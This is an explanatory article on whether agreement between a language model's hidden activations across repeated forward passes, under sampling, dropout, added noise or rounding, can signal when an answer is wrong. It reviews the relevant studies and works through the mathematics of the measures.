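# Activation stability across repeated forward passes as an uncertainty signal for language models

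## Forward passes, hidden activations and uncertainty

Activation stability is the degree to which a language model's internal state stays the same across several runs on the same input. An activation stability score expresses this as one number per input, in the hope that a high score indicates a trustworthy answer. The topic is part of uncertainty quantification, the area of machine learning that studies how reliable individual predictions are. According to *ActMap* (2026), which presents a rival method, operators use a reliability score for each answer to have a system abstain, look the matter up, or pass the answer to a human reviewer.

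*When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposed the explicit score that compares two runs layer by layer, but it is one small study. Most of the evidence on whether such scores work comes from related methods, which compare sampled answers, add noise or train a classifier on the model's internal state.

### From a prompt to a token

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of" to show non-experts the inside of a language model. The model is a decoder-only transformer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) identifies the decoder-only, GPT-like variant as the most successful.

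The software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises these vectors in turn. The vector that a layer produces for one token position is a hidden activation. A ten-token prompt in a model with 28 layers produces 280 hidden activations.

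Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network applied at each position separately, transforms what is there. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving out a normalisation step, as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

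where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$. The additions matter for anyone comparing two runs. A difference that enters at layer 5 travels on into layers 6, 7 and beyond unless something later cancels it, so the layers do not give independent readings.

In a decoder-only model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position, at "of", has access to the whole prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes the activation there as the only state from which the model can produce the next token. The unembedding converts the last layer's activation into one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function rescales those numbers into probabilities, which might include 0.95 for "Rome". The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

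That computation, from input tokens to output probabilities, is one forward pass, and it yields one token. For a longer answer, the software appends the token to the text and repeats the computation, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes. The whole execution, including all the generated tokens, is called a run. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed throughout.

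One reason to study activations as well as the output is that they carry the answer before it appears. Researchers can apply the unembedding to a middle layer and see which tokens its activation is closest to, a technique known as the logit lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a pattern of early guesses and later refinement, and cites earlier findings that the top token stops changing before the last layer. Activations also causally affect the output. Lincroft and colleagues take the single layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and copy it into layer 20 of a prompt about the Colosseum, which changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens ranks "France" first for the copied activation and "Paris" only third, so its readings are approximate.

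### The stability hypothesis

Two runs on the same input can differ because of sampled tokens, deliberately added noise or rounding in the arithmetic. The intuition behind activation stability is that these small disturbances should not change a model's internal state much if it strongly favors one answer. For example, thousands of training texts place the Colosseum in Rome, so a slight disturbance should have little effect on how the model represents that fact. If training left only weak or conflicting traces of a fact, the same disturbance might change the computation's result from one run to the next.

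A testable form of this hypothesis is that, across many inputs, answers are correct more often when the activations of repeated runs agree more closely. Wrong answers whose activations agree just as closely as those of correct answers would count against it.

The nearest thing to a published theory comes from Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*. They treat the model as a dynamical system, a system whose state evolves step by step, with layers as the steps. For a point $h$ inside a region of solid knowledge, a small push $\delta$ should make little difference to the result:

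$$\|F(h+\delta) - F(h)\| < \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|\delta\| < \varepsilon_0.$$

Here $F$ is the computation that follows, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are small tolerances. In their account, questions far outside the model's knowledge can also be stable, because the model consistently replies that it does not know. Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) should cluster at the unstable boundary between these regions.

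So even under this theory, stability alone does not mean knowledge. The map also has no region for false answers that survive disturbance, though such answers seem familiar to people who observe chatbots. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) states that "a locked-in hallucination is a stable hallucination". It also found that paired runs in its setting diverged 35% of the time from sampling alone, so disagreement does not necessarily signal an error either.

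Luan and colleagues report experimental gains from a small trained classifier, not from raw agreement between runs. They trained it on activations, with answers labelled right or wrong, and penalised it whenever its confidence rose as the disturbance grew. With Llama-2-7B, it beat an ordinary classifier by about seven points out of 100 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and by 0.2 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. With Qwen-3-4B, it did slightly worse than the ordinary classifier on PopQA, a factual question set. These results are decent evidence for a trained detector, but only indirect evidence about a score computed without labelled answers.

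### Repeating, being confident and being right

A stability score might track whether the model is consistent across passes, whether it is confident, or whether it is correct. People easily conflate these, and arguments for such scores rely heavily on the conflation.

Suppose a model is asked which city the Colosseum is in, and it gives "Rome" a probability of 0.3 and no other token more than 0.1. Greedy decoding returns "Rome" on every run, even though the model's confidence is low. Sampling returns "Rome" on only about three runs in ten, although the model's knowledge is the same. "Rome" is correct because the Colosseum is there, regardless of the token's probability or how often it is returned.

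*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), an audit of 265,000 sampled answers, shows that a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. Fifty-three people each put assigned questions to OpenAI models, 50 times per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 (a model from 2025) reached at least 80% agreement with itself in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step prompting, the error rate at the same level of agreement was 28%.

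Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, at 0.20 to 0.59. But the same level of agreement meant quite different things for different models. Ding measured agreement between answers, not activations, so the result does not refute the stability hypothesis. It does show that persistent errors, wrong answers that a model repeats on most runs, are common enough on hard questions to matter for any score built on repetition.

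### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to randomness in the thing predicted. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no further training data would allow a better forecast than 50% heads. Epistemic uncertainty is due to gaps in the model's knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists niche technical subjects and events after the end of training as typical cases.

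In language, aleatoric uncertainty often arises because a question has several good answers. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model may have learned a fact well and still word it differently each time. A score meant to detect gaps in the model's knowledge should not change with the wording.

The usefulness of activations as an uncertainty signal depends on the token position at which they are read. When a model is asked to name the result of a coin flip, repeated forward passes over the prompt should give almost the same activations and the same even odds, even though sampling will return heads on some runs and tails on others. Once the model has written "heads" in one run and "tails" in another, the inputs differ, so the activations that follow will differ too.

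*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model of a situation and epistemic in another. For example, someone who knew a coin's exact position and speed could predict how it would land, so the uncertainty of a coin toss is aleatoric only in a model that leaves those details out. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Suppose the data have ruled out all but two candidate models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". *Position* (2025), a critical review of the terminology, notes that epistemic uncertainty is then maximal under a definition based on disagreement but near zero under one based on the number of surviving candidates.

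Ou and colleagues say that dividing uncertainty into two types is too crude for language models. They instead sort it by whether it comes from the input, the weights, the token probabilities or the decoding. Sorting by source is more useful for studying activation stability, because what the model has learned is the same in two runs with identical weights. A difference between the runs therefore does not necessarily measure the model's ignorance.

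### How to judge a score

Suppose a model answers five questions and each answer receives a score. The figures are invented.

| Answer | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes |
| B | 0.90 | no |
| C | 0.80 | yes |
| D | 0.60 | yes |
| E | 0.40 | no |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Three correct answers (A, C and D) and two wrong ones (B and E) make six pairs. A outscores both B and E, while C and D outscore only E. The correct answer therefore scores higher in four of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

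If a score is a calibrated probability, about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are correct. The five scores average 0.73 and 60% of the answers are right, so the score looks overconfident, though five answers are far too few to tell. Expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between score and accuracy across groups of answers with similar scores. Ding treated agreement as a probability and found a gap of 0.41 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA.

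Ranking and calibration are separate properties of a score. Halving every score in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.67 but lowers the average to 0.365, well below the accuracy. This matters for activation stability because a similarity between vectors is not a probability. A similarity of 0.96 gives no reason to expect 96% accuracy until someone has matched scores to outcomes on other questions.

In selective prediction, the system answers only when the score is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957. The two basic measures are coverage, the share of questions answered, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. With a threshold of 0.5, the system gives four of the five answers and gets one wrong, a risk of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 leaves only A and B, and the risk rises to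 50% because the wrong answer has one of the two highest scores. A persistent error with very stable activations would have the same effect.

### Where the two-pass score came from

Sahoo and colleagues asked whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, performs the steps a problem needs, which they called "faithful" reasoning, or relies on superficial patterns. They posted their paper on 3 March 2026, and it was accepted to a workshop on latent reasoning at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Latent reasoning means intermediate steps that a model carries out in its activations without writing them down.

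The measure combined three quantities. Activation stability, the agreement between two forward passes across all layers, had a weight of 0.35. A comparison of the number of steps in the problem with the number of layers where the size of the activations changes sharply also had a weight of 0.35. The third quantity, weighted 0.30, was higher when the model used its depth in proportion to the problem's difficulty. The measure included stability on the premise that faithful reasoning should produce consistent internal representations across runs.

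Later in the same paper, Sahoo and colleagues label a wrong answer with a stability score of at least 0.65 a "silent failure", meaning that it is confident and incorrect. This label assumes a link between stability and confidence that an experiment would have to establish. They acknowledge that their metrics lack formal guarantees and need theoretical grounding. They also define stability over "two independent forward passes" without saying what would make the passes differ, and it is not obvious that anything would when the weights and input are fixed.

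## Why two passes over the same input can differ

A forward pass multiplies, adds and rescales numbers in a fixed sequence, with no random steps. If the weights, the tokens and the order of the arithmetic stay the same, two passes produce identical activations. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got the same result to the last bit every time.

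If two passes produce identical activations, every layer similarity is exactly 1 for right and wrong answers alike. The stability score then cannot separate them, and its AUROC is 0.5 for any model and any set of questions. A useful score needs a source of variation between passes. Sahoo and colleagues do not name one, though the choice of source determines what the score measures.

Ou and colleagues write the process of answering as

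$$y = f_{\text{decoding}}\big(P_{\mathcal V}(x,\theta)\big),$$

where $x$ is the input, $\theta$ the weights, $P_{\mathcal V}$ the token probabilities and $f_{\text{decoding}}$ the procedure that turns them into text. Sampling puts randomness into $f_{\text{decoding}}$. Dropout, which switches off random units, amounts to changing $\theta$ from pass to pass, and under some assumptions so does noise added to activations. Rounding has no place in the formula, because it concerns how the hardware evaluates $P_{\mathcal V}$, which the mathematics treats as exact.

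### Sampled tokens

Most people meet variation between runs because chatbots sample their tokens. Let $z_1, \dots, z_t$ be the tokens so far, first the prompt and then whatever the model has generated. Because each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, the activation of layer $\ell$ at position $t$ is

$$h_{\ell,t} = f_\ell(z_1, \dots, z_t),$$

with the same function $f_\ell$ in every run. As with the coin flip, two runs agree at every prompt position and diverge only from the first generated token that differs.

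Under sampling, a score computed from activations at the prompt positions is always 1. If it is computed from the generated positions instead, it measures how similar the model's representations of the two generated texts are.

Repetition adds little when the answer is a single token. Two runs draw the same token with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. If "Rome" has a probability of 0.95, two runs agree about 90% of the time. If "Rome" has 0.3 and seven other cities have 0.1 each, they agree 16% of the time. Anyone with access to the probabilities can compute these figures from a single pass, whereas two runs give only a very noisy estimate. Repetition can add more for longer answers, because nobody can list all the possible continuations, but the choice of wording also changes the activations. If one run begins with "Rome" and another with "It is in",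 their activations differ from then on even though the answer is the same.

Several methods compare activations across many sampled answers. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B-chat. It reached an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.774 for word overlap between the answers and 0.793 for an entropy computed from token probabilities. In that test, at least, the activations added little information to the text and the probabilities.

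### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique that sets a random subset of a network's units to zero at each step, so that the network cannot come to depend on any single unit. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends, but Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. Their method runs the same input through the network $T$ times, dropping a new random set of units each time. The average of the $T$ outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. The trained weights do not change, and the passes can run in parallel.

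What makes this more than an ad hoc stress test is its Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian treats the weights as unknown and asks how plausible each possible setting is given the training data. The resulting distribution is the posterior, and the spread of predictions across it is epistemic uncertainty. For a large network nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Dropping a unit, however, has the same effect as zeroing the column of weights that reads from it:

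$$W_i = M_i \,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j} \in \{0,1\},$$

where $M_i$ is the trained weight matrix and $z_i$ the random mask. The masks thus define a distribution over weights. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training brings this distribution close to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a standard probabilistic model of functions. For a network that predicts one number, the estimated variance is

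$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat y_t^{\,2} - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the output of pass $t$ and $\tau^{-1}$ is the variance of the noise in the data.

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" describes a test in which a small network, trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Hawaii, had to extrapolate far beyond its training data. With dropout off, the network gave a senseless value with no sign of uncertainty. The value was still senseless with dropout on, but the passes disagreed widely, which showed that the prediction was uncertain.

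An activation stability score based on dropout would compare the hidden activations of two passes with different dropout masks. Part of the difference would come from the masks themselves. For example, if an independently chosen random tenth of the entries is set to zero in each of two copies of a long vector, the copies have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, whatever the vector represents. The effect is usually weaker in a transformer, because dropout typically acts only on what attention or the MLP adds to the residual stream. Still, the absolute level of the score depends heavily on the dropout rate, so only differences between inputs at the same rate could carry information about the model's knowledge.

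The bigger obstacle is that the Bayesian argument covers networks trained with dropout, and many language models were trained without it. Liu and colleagues point out that the Llama family has no dropout layers. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) leaves Monte Carlo dropout out of its comparison because none of its four language models had trained with dropout. Dropout can still be added to such a model, but there is then no reason to treat the masks as samples from a posterior, and agreement between passes measures only how well the model tolerates a disturbance it wasn't trained to handle. When Liu and colleagues dropped 1% of the outputs of the upper MLP layers, accuracy on CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. With additive noise instead, accuracy was 70.8%. They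 call the drop significant, though it is under three points, and the difference between dropout and noise depends on the size chosen for each disturbance.

### A test of dropout on 19 transformers

Caiado and Hahsler (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*. They fine-tuned each of 19 transformers, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, to label statements true or false. Half of the 1,000 items tested what they call memory, by asking whether an answer fitted a question about a Wikipedia passage. The other half tested what they call reasoning, by asking whether a sentence plausibly continued an everyday scene. They kept 200 items for testing and ran each model 100 times per item at each of five dropout settings.

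At the usual dropout rate of 0.1, ten of the 19 models were less accurate than with dropout off. The accuracy of a RoBERTa model specialised in question answering fell from 0.735 to 0.497, which is about what guessing would score on a balanced true-or-false test. ALBERT lost 15 percentage points and a DeBERTa model lost 10. At a rate of 0.6, average memory accuracy across all models dropped from 0.792 to 0.533.

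These figures give a fair reason to check how dropout affects a given model before switching it on, but some of the wider conclusions are weaker. The abstract calls the degradation severe in 53% of models, but six of those ten models lost 4.4 points or less, and an accuracy measured on 200 items has a standard error of about three points. Caiado and Hahsler also scored each pass separately, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's procedure averages the passes before making a prediction. Averaging could well recover some of the lost accuracy.

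The results also do not support the claim that reasoning withstands dropout better than memory. Average reasoning accuracy was 0.508 with dropout off and 0.497 at the highest rate. The models were already guessing with dropout off, so dropout could not lower their accuracy much.

Caiado and Hahsler's experiment did not compare hidden activations or examine whether disagreement between passes identifies wrong answers. It measured each model's stability with one number, the standard deviation of its accuracy over the 100 passes. A model can keep the same accuracy on every pass while changing which items it gets right. GPT-Neo had a standard deviation of 0.000, and Caiado and Hahsler warn that a stable model may be consistently wrong.

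In their results, ALBERT's accuracy varied between passes even with dropout supposedly off. The standard deviation was 0.013, but identical passes would give zero. Their software set the dropout rates for attention and feed-forward layers by name, so a likely explanation is that some other dropout layer kept its default rate. Anyone who reports similarities below 1 between supposedly identical passes should first rule out dropout that is still active.

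Some researchers have looked for alternatives that keep the repeated passes but don't delete units. Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, randomly switch each unit between two activation functions, the simple curves that networks apply to their intermediate values. They do this during training and keep doing it afterwards. So far they have tested the method only on images, and it requires control over training, which users of a finished language model do not have.

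*FLUE* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses a single pass instead of repeated ones. It takes the activations of several neighbouring layers, provided that they point in similar directions, and mixes them with random weights to produce a set of samples. This similarity is between layers of one run, so a high value does not mean that two runs agree. The paper offers a proof that the method approximates Monte Carlo dropout, but only in a limit where the layers point the same way and the random weights become constant, so almost nothing varies between samples. The case for the method therefore rests on its practical results, an average AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA across eight models.

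### Noise added to activations

Adding noise needs no special training and works on any model whose internals are accessible. Liu and colleagues give the most complete account of this method for language models. They use the following procedure for each question.

1. Draw a noise vector $\epsilon$ with one entry per dimension, each uniform between 0 and a small number $\alpha$.
2. Generate an answer in the usual way, but add $\epsilon$ to the MLP output in roughly the top third of the layers, at every token. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and receives the noise in layers 20 to 32.
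3. Repeat with a new noise vector until there are ten answers.
4. Extract the final answers and compute their entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of runs that gave answer $j$. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero.

A high entropy counts as a warning that the majority answer is wrong.

Because the noise vector stays fixed throughout one answer, adding it is equivalent to changing a constant term, the bias, in each affected MLP. Each answer therefore comes from a slightly different model, and Liu and colleagues treat these models as samples from an approximate posterior. The approximation is crude because it is centred near the trained weights, the experimenter sets its width by choosing $\alpha$, and it uses no training data. Calling the resulting spread epistemic uncertainty is therefore a modelling choice, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's work the training procedure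 gave grounds for the name.

Liu and colleagues' cleanest experiment used greedy decoding, so noise was the only source of variation. On the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Llama-2-7B-chat's answers varied more when the majority answer was wrong. The entropies from noise alone had a correlation of 0.58 with those from sampling alone. Liu and colleagues took this to mean that the two sources of variation provide partly different information, and they combined them in the main experiments.

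The table shows the AUROC of answer entropy with and without noise. Both cases used sampling at a temperature of 0.5. A higher temperature makes sampling choose less probable tokens more often, while a temperature of zero always selects the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
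| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

Noise helped in nearly every case, by two to seven points on GSM8K but by less than two on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gain is larger on GSM8K because small disturbances accumulate over the many steps of a worked solution, whereas a trivia answer is only a few tokens long. Zero-centred noise did almost as well as positive noise. In one ablation, adding noise to the lower or middle layers worked slightly better than adding it to the upper ones.

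The noise level $\alpha$ was tuned separately for each model and dataset on validation questions with known answers, and the chosen values ranged from 0.01 to 0.11. With a single level for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scaled to the size of its activations, the AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.765 to 0.799, compared with 0.827 for the tuned level. Users without labelled questions can expect gains closer to the smaller of these, or below it.

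Liu and colleagues measure how much the answers vary when noise disturbs the activations, but not how far two disturbed runs drift apart inside the model. They suggest that the stability of hidden activations might be a better guide than the output, arguing that activations represent meaning more abstractly. Of the five other uncertainty measures they tried on TriviaQA, however, the one computed from activations gained least from the noise, about half a point, which hints against the idea. Their experiments support the general premise that wrong answers change more easily under disturbance, but do not show whether comparing activations would detect this as well as comparing answers does.

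### Rounding and batch effects

Even with sampling off and no added noise, commercial chatbots can give different answers to the same prompt. This happens because computers store floating-point numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first sum, but it evaluates $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1.

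Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differences to how servers batch requests. A server handles many users' requests together, and the software splits its long sums differently depending on how many there are. The order of addition, and with it the rounding, therefore depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), written for a widely used inference system, gives the same explanation. Thinking Machines Lab rejects, for language models, the common explanation that the thousands of parallel units in a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order and add up their results as they arrive. The operations in a typical forward pass always add in the same order when they receive the same batch of requests, which is why the repeated matrix multiplication never varied.

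Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab used replacement routines that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical. Deterministic software was slower in a separate benchmark with a smaller model, where the best version took 42 seconds and the standard software took 26.

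Batch size is one of several causes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of GPUs also change the responses, and that the problem is worst for reasoning models, where a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

Unlike sampling, rounding can change the activations at the prompt positions, before the model has generated anything, which is useful for a stability score. The changes are tiny as long as the tokens agree. Once rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, the inputs differ, and the activations then vary in the same way as under sampling.

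Rounding has a serious drawback as an uncertainty signal, though, because nobody controls its size. A researcher who processes the same prompt twice in the same way on one machine gets a similarity of exactly 1. On a shared server, the same prompt might score slightly below 1 when the server is busy. Scores from the two setups are therefore not comparable, and on the server, part of the difference between two questions' scores may come from other users' traffic. A divergence can also mean very little. In the Feynman example, both continuations were true, since Queens is part of New York City.

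### What small disturbances measure

For small disturbances, a short calculation shows what a cosine between two runs responds to. Let $h$ be the undisturbed activation at some layer. Add noise $\xi$ at an earlier point in the network, with mean zero and independent entries of variance $s^2$. If the noise is small, the activation changes by about $J\xi$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to the disturbed values. Two runs with separate noise therefore have activations

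$$h_1 \approx h + J\xi_1, \qquad h_2 \approx h + J\xi_2.$$

The cosine ignores length and depends only on the angle between the two vectors. A shift along $h$ lengthens or shortens the vector without turning it. The matrix

$$P = I - \frac{h h^{\top}}{\|h\|^2}$$

removes that part of a shift and keeps the part at right angles to $h$. For small shifts the angle is approximately the sideways difference divided by the length of $h$:

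$$\varphi \approx \frac{\|P J(\xi_1 - \xi_2)\|}{\|h\|}.$$

Since $1 - \cos\varphi \approx \varphi^2/2$ for small angles, and since each entry of $\xi_1 - \xi_2$ has variance $2s^2$, averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[1 - \cos(h_1, h_2)] \approx \frac{s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(P J J^{\top})}{\|h\|^2}.$$

The trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) is the total sensitivity across all the sideways directions. Comparing one noisy run with an undisturbed one gives half this value.

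An invented two-dimensional example shows the effect of each term. Let $s = 0.5$, and suppose that noise reaches the layer magnified three times in the horizontal direction and unchanged in the vertical, so that $JJ^{\top}$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If $h = (10, 0)$, the larger shift runs along $h$ and does not affect the cosine. The expected dissimilarity is $0.25 \times 1 / 100 = 0.0025$, so the cosine is 0.9975. If $h = (0, 10)$, the larger shift is perpendicular to $h$, so the dissimilarity is nine times as great and the cosine is 0.9775. Doubling the length of $h$ divides either dissimilarity by four.

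Under small noise, activation stability measures local insensitivity relative to the activation's size. A layer with large activations therefore looks stable even if a disturbance moves them far in absolute terms. The formula also counts all directions perpendicular to the activation equally, including those that don't affect later layers, so the activation may turn noticeably without changing the answer. A small turn in a direction that matters for the next token could change the answer but barely affect the score. Luan and colleagues' condition concerns the result of the later computation, so it doesn't count movements that leave that result unchanged.

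Nothing in the formula refers to whether the answer is true, so the stability hypothesis remains an empirical question.

The experimenter chooses the noise level $s$, so a similarity of 0.98 means little unless $s$ is also reported. Very small disturbances can also go undetected if the similarity is stored at low precision. If rounding moved an activation by 1% of its length, perpendicular to its direction, the cosine would be 0.99995. Software that stores the cosine in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, would round this to 1.

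If the entries of the noise have unequal variances or depend on each other, their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ replaces $s^2 I$, and $s^2 JJ^{\top}$ becomes $J\Sigma J^{\top}$. This covers dropout at a low rate, where the variance at each unit grows with the square of the unit's value. It does not cover sampled tokens, because replacing one token with another is a jump, and the linear approximation behind $J$ no longer applies.

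The calculation also casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' finding that shared noise works better than separate noise. They reuse the same noise vector in every affected layer because, they argue, separate vectors partly cancel as the layers add up. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, shared noise gave an AUROC of 0.827 and separate noise 0.802, at the same $\alpha$. Counting only the path on which each layer's output passes straight through to the end, separate noise over eight layers adds up to a variance of $8s^2$ and shared noise to $64s^2$. Shared noise was therefore a much larger disturbance, and with the same model on CSQA, the AUROC rose steadily as they increased $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 0.09. Separate noise with a larger $\alpha$ might have done just as well.

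### The gradient-norm estimate

Grünefeld and colleagues reach a similar quantity without any repeated passes. They ask how much the probability $p$ that the model gives its answer would change if the weights were slightly different. With $g$ for the gradient of $p$, the list of its derivatives with respect to every weight, the same straight-line approximation gives

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p] \approx g^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}[\theta]\,g \approx \sigma^2 \|g\|^2.$$

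The second step assumes that all the weights are equally uncertain and vary independently, with an unknown variance $\sigma^2$. They defend this drastic assumption partly on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. A better covariance would require the training data, which developers rarely release, and estimates from other text bias the result toward whatever that text covers. In a test with newsgroup posts, the simple assumption preserved the ranking of uncertainties better than estimates from any single topic did.

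The gradient norm is closely related to activation stability, but the noise goes into the weights instead of the activations, and only a single probability is compared instead of a whole vector. The Jacobian $J$ then shrinks to the single row $g^{\top}$, and $JJ^{\top}$ is $\|g\|^2$. Unlike the cosine, the gradient norm counts movement along $h$, does not divide by the length of $h$, and measures change in the output directly. It takes one backward pass after the answer, and Grünefeld and colleagues measured it as 46 to 107 times faster than methods that sample extra answers.

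On small synthetic problems where the posterior can be computed almost exactly, the gradient norm ranked inputs much as the true epistemic uncertainty did, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.99. It was poor at detecting wrong answers from language models, with an AUROC averaged over four models of 0.52 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. $p(1-p)$, which needs only the token probabilities, reached 0.60 on both. Adding the gradient norm to $p(1-p)$ gave 0.63 on TruthfulQA, the best result there. The sum reached 0.61 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.69 for asking the model to judge its own answer.

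Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that a model can make factual errors even when plausible settings of its weights agree. Liu and colleagues' smallest gains also came on TriviaQA, and the two results suggest that sensitivity to small disturbances is a weak guide to errors of factual recall. The scale of such measures also does not carry over between models. A classifier that Grünefeld and colleagues trained on the uncertainty estimates of three models did no better than chance on the fourth. For some models, a larger gradient norm went with correct answers instead of wrong ones.

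## Comparing the activations of two passes at one layer

To compare two runs at one layer, a researcher has to reduce their activations to a single number, the layer similarity. The usual choice is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two activation vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

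A layer produces a vector for every token position, so each run supplies many vectors. At each layer, Sahoo and colleagues flatten these by joining them end to end into one vector per run. With $n$ tokens and $d$ coordinates per token, this vector has length $n \cdot d$. The layer similarity is the cosine between the two runs' vectors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 3,584 coordinates per token, so a text of 100 tokens gives a vector of 358,400 numbers.

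Flattening does not count all positions equally. Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the two runs' activations at position $t$. The dot product of the long vectors is the sum of the dot products at the separate positions, so

$$\mathrm{sim} = \frac{\sum_t \|a_t\|\,\|b_t\|\cos(a_t,b_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \|a_t\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \|b_t\|^2}}.$$

If the activation at each position has the same length in both passes, the cosine similarity between the passes' concatenated activations is the average of the cosines at each position, weighted by squared length. In a hypothetical sequence of 100 positions, the first activation has length 13,000 and the other 99 have length 100. If the cosine is 1 at the first position and 0 at the others, the overall similarity is still 0.994. If the other activations had length 1,000, it would be 0.63.

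### Which positions to compare

Flattening requires both runs to have the same number of tokens. Sahoo and colleagues define $n$ as the number of input tokens. If they compared only the input tokens, the lengths always matched, but the sampled tokens could not affect the result. If they also compared the generated solutions, the lengths would usually have differed, and they do not say how they handled that.

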